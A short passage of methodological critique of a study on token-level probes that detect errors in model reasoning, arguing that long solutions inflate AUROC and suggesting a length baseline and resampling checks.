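But that rule is also more likely to flag long solutions. If every token has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a 100-token solution has a 10% chance of at least one, and a 500-token solution has a 39% chance. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions and are more often wrong, so even a probe with no information about errors could score above 0.5. A baseline using solution length would show how much this matters, but the study doesn't include one.

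The labels also apply to whole solutions, so the AUROCs don't show whether the highest-scoring token is where the reasoning went wrong. Combining these probes with resampling would be a good way to check. If their scores rise at the tokens where the likely answer switches from right to wrong, the probes could detect those switches in a single pass, without the million tokens that resampling uses.
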